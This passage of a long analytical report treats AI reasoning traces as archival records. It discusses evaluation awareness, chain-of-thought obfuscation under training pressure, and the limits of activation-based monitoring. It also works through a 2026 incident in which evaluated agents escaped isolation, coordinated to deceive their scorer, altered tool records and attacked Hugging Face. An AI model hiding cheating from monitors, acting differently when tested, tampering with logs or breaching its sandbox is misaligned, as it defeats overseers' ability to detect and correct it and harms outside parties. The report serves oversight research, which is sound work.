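- On six evaluations, steering towards the idea of being tested raised the rate and steering away lowered it.
- On eleven evaluations, more realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

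These checks suggest that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages are useful mainly for comparing sets of transcripts, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 descriptions would wrongly flag about 39% of transcripts. The low rate in real coding sessions suggests that false alarms are much rarer than that.

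The method also misses cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the text did. Few of the 50 tokens fell near the short passage where the model wrote about being tested, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention testing.

Studies with probes have also found signs that models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with AUROC scores above 0.7 at the best layer. A random probe served as a control. A score only a little above 0.7 would be too low to classify a single transcript with confidence. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's rates of 6.5% for unwritten and 0.8% for written evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview.

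Researchers can find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by editing its written reasoning or its internal activations. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misconduct from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misconduct became more common. A test trace that shows no misconduct may therefore make a model look better behaved than it is elsewhere, even if the trace never mentions testing.

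Researchers have also built a model to check these methods. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how they trained it to add a meaningless marker to its response when it recognises a test, without describing the test in words. The marker gives researchers a known answer against which to check a probe or a description. A method that passes this check could still fail on models whose awareness did not come from this training.

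### Errors and limited access

Descriptions of activations often contain invented details. One description of a rhyme about a carrot included a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could test this only for claims about the text the model had read. Claims about the model's reasons cannot be checked against the transcript and may be less reliable.

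A description can contain enough clues to reconstruct or identify an activation accurately while misstating what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Descriptions can also omit information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

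Examining a whole trace this way becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, because an autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation. An assessor should choose which passages to examine before seeing any descriptions, since it is easy to find a suggestive phrase among hundreds of descriptions. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model deliberately trained to misbehave. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one.

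For most commercial models, only the developer has the activations. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should be able to read and steer them, perhaps in a secure facility. Until evaluators have that access, the clinic would have to ask its provider, which may have an interest in the result. The clinic should ask which tokens and layers the provider examined, what controls it used, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the analysis.

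### When the text and the internal evidence disagree

Suppose the clinic's agent uses an open-weight model. A description of the activations just before the delete command refers to a colleague's permission to delete the folder, but the written reasoning mentions only that nobody had opened the files. The description may reflect only the notes file, which was in the prompt. The assessor should check whether the permission also appears in descriptions of the activations at that point in runs where the model chose a different folder.

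The next step is to suppress the model's internal representation of the permission in some runs, and an unrelated representation of the same size in others. If the agent deletes old-scans much less often in the first set of runs but not in the second, the written reasoning left out a cause. The replays without the former employee's line would then support the same conclusion by a different method. The stated reason could still be partly right, since the dates may also have influenced the choice.

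If suppressing the permission has no effect, the assessor should not replace the written reason with the one in the description. The description may be wrong, or the model may have reached the same decision in another way. Failing to find a hidden reason doesn't confirm the written one either, because these methods miss a lot.

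## Judging the conditions under which the reasoning was written

Few assessors can examine a model's activations, and nobody can replay a run once its model version is unavailable, but assessors can still ask how the reasoning was written. Similarly, a bank trusts its ledgers mainly because it knows how its clerks fill them in, and much less because anyone has checked each entry.

### Records that nobody wrote for posterity

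Hilary Jenkinson, the English archivist who wrote *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), thought archives deserved trust because nobody had drawn them up for the benefit of later readers, a quality he called impartiality. A clerk who entered a payment in 1650 wanted the accounts to balance. The clerk did not know what questions a historian would use the ledger to answer three centuries later, and so had no reason to slant the entry towards any particular answer.

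Reasoning text seems to have something like it. The clinic's agent generated the sentence about unopened files while working towards a command, and did not address it to the office manager or an investigator. If training had scored only whether such tasks succeeded, it would not have favoured sentences that look good to an investigator.

The comparison with the people Jenkinson wrote about fails at an important point, because a developer who reads a model's reasoning can also influence it. The developer can score huge numbers of reasoning samples and train the model to write more of what scored well before the run begins, whereas a historian in 1950 could not influence a clerk in 1650. The clerk's colleagues would also notice a false entry when the cash did not match, but a false statement of a model's reasons can go uncorrected for as long as the task succeeds. Some models also write that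 they may be in a test, so an assessor can't assume that they generate reasoning as if nobody will read it.

Duranti's criterion of control over a record's creation also needs adapting. For reasoning text, an assessor wants tight control over the recording and as little as possible over the content. Strict rules about saving every token make a reasoning trace more reliable, just as strict rules about what a certificate must contain make a certificate more reliable. But if training enforces a rule about what the reasoning may say, the model can learn to satisfy it by changing the words while keeping the behaviour.

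### How a reward changes the text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the developer also runs a monitor, a program that reads the reasoning $c$ and gives it a score $M(c)$ for signs of cheating. If the developer subtracts that score from the reward for the result, the total is

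$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda M(c)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows an invented programming task in which an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes them, and the penalty for writing about the shortcut is 0.7.

| What the model does | Average task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
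| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without writing about it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than open cheating, as the developer intended, but cheating without mentioning it earns the most. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. If some attempts happen to use the shortcut without mentioning it, training makes such attempts more common.

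Whether a reward on the reasoning text does damage depends on how it relates to the reward on the result. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sets out a framework for judging this relationship. The two rewards support each other when producing high-scoring text also leads the model to the correct answer, and training then reinforces useful reasoning. They conflict when the behaviour that earns the most reward depends on something the text must not mention, as in the table. The framework correctly predicted how monitorable the reasoning would be in two environments, one where models could plant a backdoor in code and one where they tracked a series of coin flips. However, these tasks are simple, and real training combines many rewards at once.

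A developer can also affect the reasoning without grading it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalised models only for their final output. When models were penalised for mentioning a certain form of cheating in the output, they stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, even though it was relevant to the task. The same weights generate both texts, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. A developer's truthful statement that it never graded the reasoning therefore doesn't rule out that training changed what the reasoning includes.

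### Deliberate and accidental pressure

OpenAI tested direct pressure on reasoning in 2025, using models it has since replaced. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it learned to pass the tests without solving the tasks. A monitor given the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cases of two common cheats, while one given only its actions caught 60%. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

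Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of runs, and its reasoning omits one in ten of those shortcuts. A trace that mentions no shortcut then has about a 1.1% chance of hiding one. If training raises the omission rate to four in ten while the model takes as many shortcuts as before, the chance rises to about 4.3%, and an assessor can't tell from the trace alone which rate applies.

Developers have also put pressure on reasoning by accident. OpenAI had committed to putting no direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, but later found that it had graded reasoning in some training runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that this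 evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Reasoning can evidently still look informative after some grading, so the assessor needs to know whether grading took place, how much there was, and what it rewarded.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such errors can make a model's deliberate misconduct look unintentional, because the reasoning that would have shown the intention is misleading. It also warns that a developer may use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could then inherit the distortion. In archival terms, a trace's conditions of creation would include the training of the model's predecessors. The post adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable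 reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so these errors are weaker evidence about its care in other safety work.

### What a model can solve without writing

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One property that affects monitorability, and is easier to measure, is how hard a problem the model can solve without writing anything down.

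A trace can show only the work that passed through the text. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before each token. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, where later steps can build on earlier ones. METR's experiment with complicated clues relied on this limit. As the limit rises, the model can do more without any written steps.

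AISI measured it with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

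An independent estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider set of tasks and estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its range for Astra is 8 minutes to an hour, most probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the test, and so few failures make that length hard to locate. The test's makers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028, and even the low end of Astra's range is above that.

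A time horizon of this kind is not a sharp boundary. One simple curve for the chance of solving a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 40 minutes and an invented $\beta$ of 1, the model would solve a one-minute task 98% of the time and a two-hour task 25% of the time. An assessor can't conclude that anything longer than 40 minutes must appear in the text.

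Much older models could already act on something as simple as the former employee's note without writing about it, so the change matters more for claims such as "the agent could not have planned this without writing it down". That argument used to be fairly strong for a plan that would take a person half an hour to work out, but it is much weaker for a model like Astra. However, mathematics may be a poor guide to planning, and an agent's run also depends on tool results that the model can't compute in advance.

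OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looked for the causes. The researchers compared how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect unwritten problem-solving and control over the reasoning text. Unwritten problem-solving improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model as it stands after learning to predict ordinary text. Perplexity comes directly from the average log-probability used earlier to score logged tokens:

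$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-\bar{\ell}}$$

The clinic's four tokens had an average log probability of −0.83 under one model and −1.91 under another, which gives perplexities of 2.3 and 6.8. The first model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. For a base model, developers calculate perplexity over a large body of text.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity in base models and what the finished models can do without writing out their reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Lower perplexity is one of the main goals of pretraining, so if the correlation holds, this unwritten ability will rise through ordinary progress even if no developer ever grades a chain of thought.

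### How far a model can shape its reasoning on instruction

The other measurable property is controllability, a model's ability to change features of its reasoning when told to. A model that can't stop using a particular word in its reasoning is less likely to be able to keep up a false account of its reasons over thousands of words.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested whether models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction such as writing the reasoning only in lower case or adding a given word to every sentence. It tested thirteen models, and the frontier models among them followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. Models often wrote that they were breaking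 the instruction but kept breaking it. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome" only 5% of the time.

Scores rose somewhat with model size and fell when models reasoned for longer. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. The score of one small open model, a version of OLMo 3, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

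OpenAI's November study, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on model-generated data. This is compatible with the March result if the effect depends on the kind of reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model only for correct mathematics does not encourage it to follow instructions about its working, but other kinds of training may reward it for doing so. The March result is therefore no reassurance about a model that was trained differently.

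AISI's December tests also suggest that the March scores are out of date. Its researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only under explicit instruction, and gave no figures for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

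Controllability is also not a measure of training pressure. The model in OpenAI's 2025 experiment left its cheating out of the text without needing an instruction to do so, because training had changed what it tended to write. OpenAI accordingly says that low controllability cannot guarantee high monitorability. Controllability and training pressure may still be connected. In a comment on Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one of the researchers guesses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored relatively high because Anthropic had put pressure on its reasoning, and that later Claude models scored lower partly because Anthropic had stopped. Anthropic's accidental training makes the second part of that guess uncertain, but an unusually high score is still a reason to ask about a model's training.

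### Illegible reasoning and reasoning without text

ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, lists usability among the qualities of a good record, alongside authenticity, reliability and integrity. A usable record is one that people can find, retrieve, display and interpret. A trace can be genuine, complete and free of any pressure, and still not be usable because people can't interpret it.

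Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research has read unusually large amounts of raw reasoning from frontier models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), an article on a podcast interview with Schoen, reports that during training, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more frequent than they are in normal English. Schoen estimates that these words keep roughly their ordinary meaning a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. In one trace, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appears in the middle of a mathematics problem, and the working then continues normally.

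Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training requires the reasoning to be standard English. This complicates Jenkinson's test, because freedom from a later reader's influence makes the text more trustworthy but also removes one of the pressures that would keep it readable. A developer could reward clarity, but that would again be a reward on the text. Historians have a similar problem with a merchant's private shorthand, but they can often learn it from the merchant's other papers. A model's vocabulary may change with the next training run, and there may be no stable meaning to recover.

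Compression causes a milder form of the same problem. If training rewards short reasoning, which takes less compute, the model may drop the connecting steps a reader needs. "Disk full. old-scans. rm." could be enough to lead the clinic's agent to its command, but it contains no reason that anyone could test. An assessor who finds such text should quote it exactly and mark its meaning as uncertain, because a fluent paraphrase would add reasons the model never wrote.

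Some architectures can reason without writing the reasoning down, which leaves no text to interpret. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more work for each word it writes. draganover reports that GPT-6 Astra is of this type. Other designs feed activations, instead of words, straight into the next step of reasoning. Under Duranti and Thibodeau's test, a record must have a fixed form and stable content, so such reasoning took place but left no record. This gap differs from a deletion because the custodian could not have prevented it. For the archived run, the assessor would have only the actions, the tool results, and whatever internal evidence the developer can recompute.

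### The case for reading it anyway

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies, government and universities argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI systems which reason in human language offer an unusual chance to detect an intention to misbehave. They reasoned that models need written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks, and often use it on easier ones even when they don't need to. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, but argued that this is true of every known method of oversight. They also called the opportunity fragile, because training pressure and new architectures could destroy it, and urged developers to take this into account. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among those who endorsed the paper.

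Later work supported the main claim. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, tested whether a reader of the reasoning could detect a change to the prompt, the process the model used, or a property of the result. Reading the reasoning worked better in practical settings than reading the actions alone, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The tests also identified simple models trained to obscure their reasoning.

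Some of the evidence of decline comes from the same people. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2025 paper. A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In the November study, Pachocki and his co-authors expect the trend to continue as models become more capable.

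AISI had reached a similar view in May 2026. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened. By December the institute had measurements from its own testing of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes continued investment in reading models' reasoning, and preparations for losing the ability to do so.

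The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning $C$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading $C$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the clinic's agent deletes old-scans in half of its runs and a folder of installation files in the other half, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which folder it deletes. Reasoning that always contains only "an unused folder can go" doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but including the folder's name removes the full bit. The method improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had deteriorated, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training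 on synthetic documents.

No monitor is used in training, which avoids the most obvious incentive to hide things. But the reward measures whether the reasoning predicts the output, and a false reason can do that as well as a true one. "Nobody has opened old-scans, so it can go" identifies the right folder and earns the full bit, even if the former employee's note was the real cause. Investigators would still need to test a model trained this way with the experiments that change the facts and run the task again.

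The dispute is mostly about monitoring, where a reader has to catch enough misconduct across many runs for the monitoring to be worthwhile. Assessing a single trace is a narrower problem, and the decline affects the two kinds of finding differently. If the reasoning sets out a plan and the tool log shows the agent carrying it out, the two together are still good evidence of what the model was doing, even for Astra. Traces that mention nothing suspicious are losing their value as evidence faster, because newer models can do more without writing it down and may omit more of what they do.

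### Questions for a developer

An assessor can rarely establish these conditions from the trace, so the developer has to disclose them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much reading the reasoning helps them do so. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends publishing standard evaluations.

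The answers should concern the exact model version in the trace. The developer should say how it searched its training runs for mistakes and what it found, because a statement of policy is not enough. OpenAI intended not to grade GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning but did so anyway.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did any reward or penalty depend on the reasoning text, by design or by mistake? In what share of training, and what did it favour? | Direct pressure can remove the mention of a behaviour and leave the behaviour in place |
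| Did graders penalise the final answers for mentioning particular things? | The same omissions can spread to the reasoning |
| Did training reward short, fluent or polite reasoning? | Missing steps or a reassuring tone may come from the reward |
| Did the model learn from other models' reasoning, and how had those models been trained? | It may have inherited their omissions |
| How hard a problem can it solve without writing, and on what kinds of task? | This limits what an assessor can infer from something's absence |
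| Does the architecture loop, or pass anything except text from one step of reasoning to the next? | Part of the reasoning may never have existed as text |
| How well does it follow instructions to change or omit parts of its reasoning, and over what length? | A high score makes a consistent false account more plausible |
| Who outside the company has read the raw reasoning and repeated these tests? | Without outside checks, the answers depend on the developer's word |

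## A worked assessment: the records of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. This was impossible for some targets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got round both restrictions through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board, where they worked together on ways to deceive the program they thought would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four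 private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

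### Who chose and held the records

OpenAI ran the agents, kept the transcripts and decided which ones the investigators received. For the first two visits, in late July and early August, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents used.

To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

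For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler search. It took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location in Artifactory followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which the investigators already had. An outsider can understand this rule and see that it leaves out any of the tens of thousands of other agents that never touched the board.

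The investigators used the fuller set to correct some of the findings. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully altered some tool records. They also discovered then that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage of a joint project.

Some important facts still rest on OpenAI's word:

- the transcripts it handed over were unredacted;
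- its rebuild of Artifactory on 6 July erased all earlier messages;
- the investigators missed no critical step between 26 June, the start of the period that OpenAI had set for them, and 6 July.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but only one of the transcripts they saw was from before 6 July. They mention no hash or checkpoint held outside OpenAI that would have let them confirm that the files were unchanged since the logging software first wrote them. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

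Readers of the published report see less of the original reasoning than the investigators did. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets where they were unsure what the model's words meant. This is good practice for an edited trace because readers can tell quotation from paraphrase, but nobody outside can check the paraphrases.

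### A copy made a week late

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the last events under investigation. During that week, agents had the means to change the board. OpenAI reports that they forged an administrator's credential for Artifactory on 13 July and gained control of a machine running it on 19 July. An administrator can usually delete stored items. Wijk and colleagues raise the risk of tampering for 19 July, but by OpenAI's dates, it may have begun on 13 July.

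OpenAI staff were also changing the system on the day of the copy. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators say what time the copy was made, so an outsider can't tell whether it was made before or after the repositories were disabled.

The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board. They found transcripts of agents trying to edit or delete messages, but none of agents succeeding, and the agents had little to gain from doing so. However, the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, when altering the board would have been easiest.

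The names on the messages are weak evidence of authorship, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 19 had published keys. They had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. The investigators established authorship mainly by matching messages to transcripts, and found that each name usually belonged to one agent.

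### Tracing 100 messages

To estimate how complete the final set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Their appendix gives these counts:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the tool call | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
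| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the tool call, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the investigators' text gives a breakdown that totals 100: 93 messages with a tool call, six with only an agent and one with neither. One message may appear in two rows, because a background script also sent one of the three messages that came after the end of a transcript. The figures in the text are therefore safer.

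Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the records capture a bit over 90% of the activity itself. They give no confidence intervals, but the Wilson formula supplies them:

| Measure | Sample result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Messages whose agent is in the set | 99 of 100 | 95% to 99.8% |
| Messages whose tool call is in the set | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

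The sample therefore supports "a bit over 90%" as a best estimate, though the true figure could be several points lower. "Well over 95%" is slightly stronger than 100 messages alone can establish. Of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board, between about 2,200 and 8,700 probably have no matching action in the transcripts. If the extra row means that the search found only 92 tool calls, the lower interval becomes 85% to 96%, but this makes little practical difference.

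The test would miss an agent that used only other channels, because OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for the board's location and the investigators drew their sample from the same location. Agents also passed messages through other parts of Artifactory, an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. If both estimates are right, the investigators had about 88% of the Artifactory messages, together with the actions behind them.

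The copy of the board also has gaps. It consists of about 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of larger files that agents had split up to fit. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. The other 1,366, or 23%, were incomplete or corrupted, but this doesn't necessarily mean the copy was damaged, because some agents stopped partway through sending a file.

### Missing segments

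Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was that the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked, were reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript, but any messages it had posted during the erased period stayed on the board. The two sampled messages from erased periods came from a single agent, which later mentioned in its reasoning that it had found messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

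Wijk and colleagues also estimated the loss without using the sampled messages. They first calculated, from the resets whose length they could judge, that 7.5% of the agents' running time on the board was missing. They then lowered the figure to between 3% and 4%. The lower figure is consistent with the tracing test, but readers cannot check the correction because OpenAI redacted the reasons for it.

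Other transcripts stop too early. The three late messages in the sample came 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the matching transcript ended. The missing endings matter more than their share of the text suggests, because an agent submits its answer at the end. This is partly why the investigators did not establish which cheating methods agents finally used. Finding no false submission in these transcripts would be weak evidence that there was none.

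### Reconstructed times

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover the missing times within the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from the transcripts' contents. Agents often saw the real time, for example in a reply from a web server. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 of its transcript and 14:30 at entry 160, the investigators would date entry 120 to 14:10.

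The investigators tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and estimates are least reliable far from any known time. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were all within a few minutes of them.

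The dates of major events agree well with OpenAI's own table.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, 10 July | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | About 04:40, 11 July | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00, 11 July | 16:07 |

The start of the message board looks like an exception. OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. They also report that the board's founder had learned how to write entries about seven hours earlier and had made several as tests. OpenAI may have counted one of those tests as the first message.

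These times are good enough to establish the order of events that happened hours apart, but they are weaker evidence of which of two agents had an idea first. In one case, the method dated an altered tool record to a time before the board existed, which the investigators attributed to an error.

### Tool records that agents altered

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, that agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands. Where this happened, the transcript contains a result that the listed command did not produce. The agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag by the permitted route, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

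In archival terms, this is mainly a reliability fault. The logging software recorded what it received, and nobody needed to edit the file afterwards, so a hash chain would not have revealed the false results. METR has since argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

The count of 96 is a lower bound. It comes from an AI model that read every transcript, and the investigators know of cases it missed, including one by the agent that founded the board. Alterations often depended on background processes that were hard for the model to follow. Some may have taken place in the missing segments, and a skilful enough alteration might leave no evidence. If the model detected three in four cases, the true number would be 128. Interest in tampering was much more common than success. At least 20% of agents clearly expressed interest,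 and looser criteria gave about 50%.

Wijk and colleagues still relied on most of the record. Every successful alteration they found was a small and obvious test, such as a harmless command that returned a made-up word. The agents had to prepare each alteration with actions that appear in the transcript, and the method could not give them results that were missing from it. The agents could edit some log files, but different software produced the transcripts that the investigators read. When the agents reasoned about tampering, they considered the automated scorer, not human readers, and a search for agents planning to falsify their chain of thought found none. If agents had moved on from tests to large deceptions, the investigators would have expected to see some alterations between these extremes, and they saw none.

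The tracing test adds some support for the transcripts' authenticity. For 93 of the 100 sampled messages, the transcript contains the action that wrote the message, and a separate system held the result. If many of these actions had been falsified, the test would probably have found more mismatches. The test does not support the authenticity of commands that had no effect outside the agent's own container, which are the easiest to falsify unnoticed.

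Resets are a harder problem. Some agents hoped to trigger one to wipe the incriminating part of their transcript. The investigators found no case where this worked, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict the finding. It acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but adds that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after it was stored, which would be compatible with false results entering the log at the start. If OpenAI means that its monitors always saw the true results, then either the monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, or one of the two accounts is wrong. OpenAI could settle this by identifying which log its report refers to.

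### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. These agents, often directing layers of subagents, searched the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

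They report several errors by the AI readers:

- one left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time;
- another invented differences between two sets of transcripts;
- a search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real;
- a general search for deception missed the altered tool records, which came to light only in follow-up work;
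- a classifier often confused messages about tampering with transcripts with messages about deceiving the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

A person can discard false hits by reading them, as the investigators did with the ten. That check can't catch cases the search missed, so claims that something was absent or rare, such as the claim that agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, depend heavily on the AI readers.

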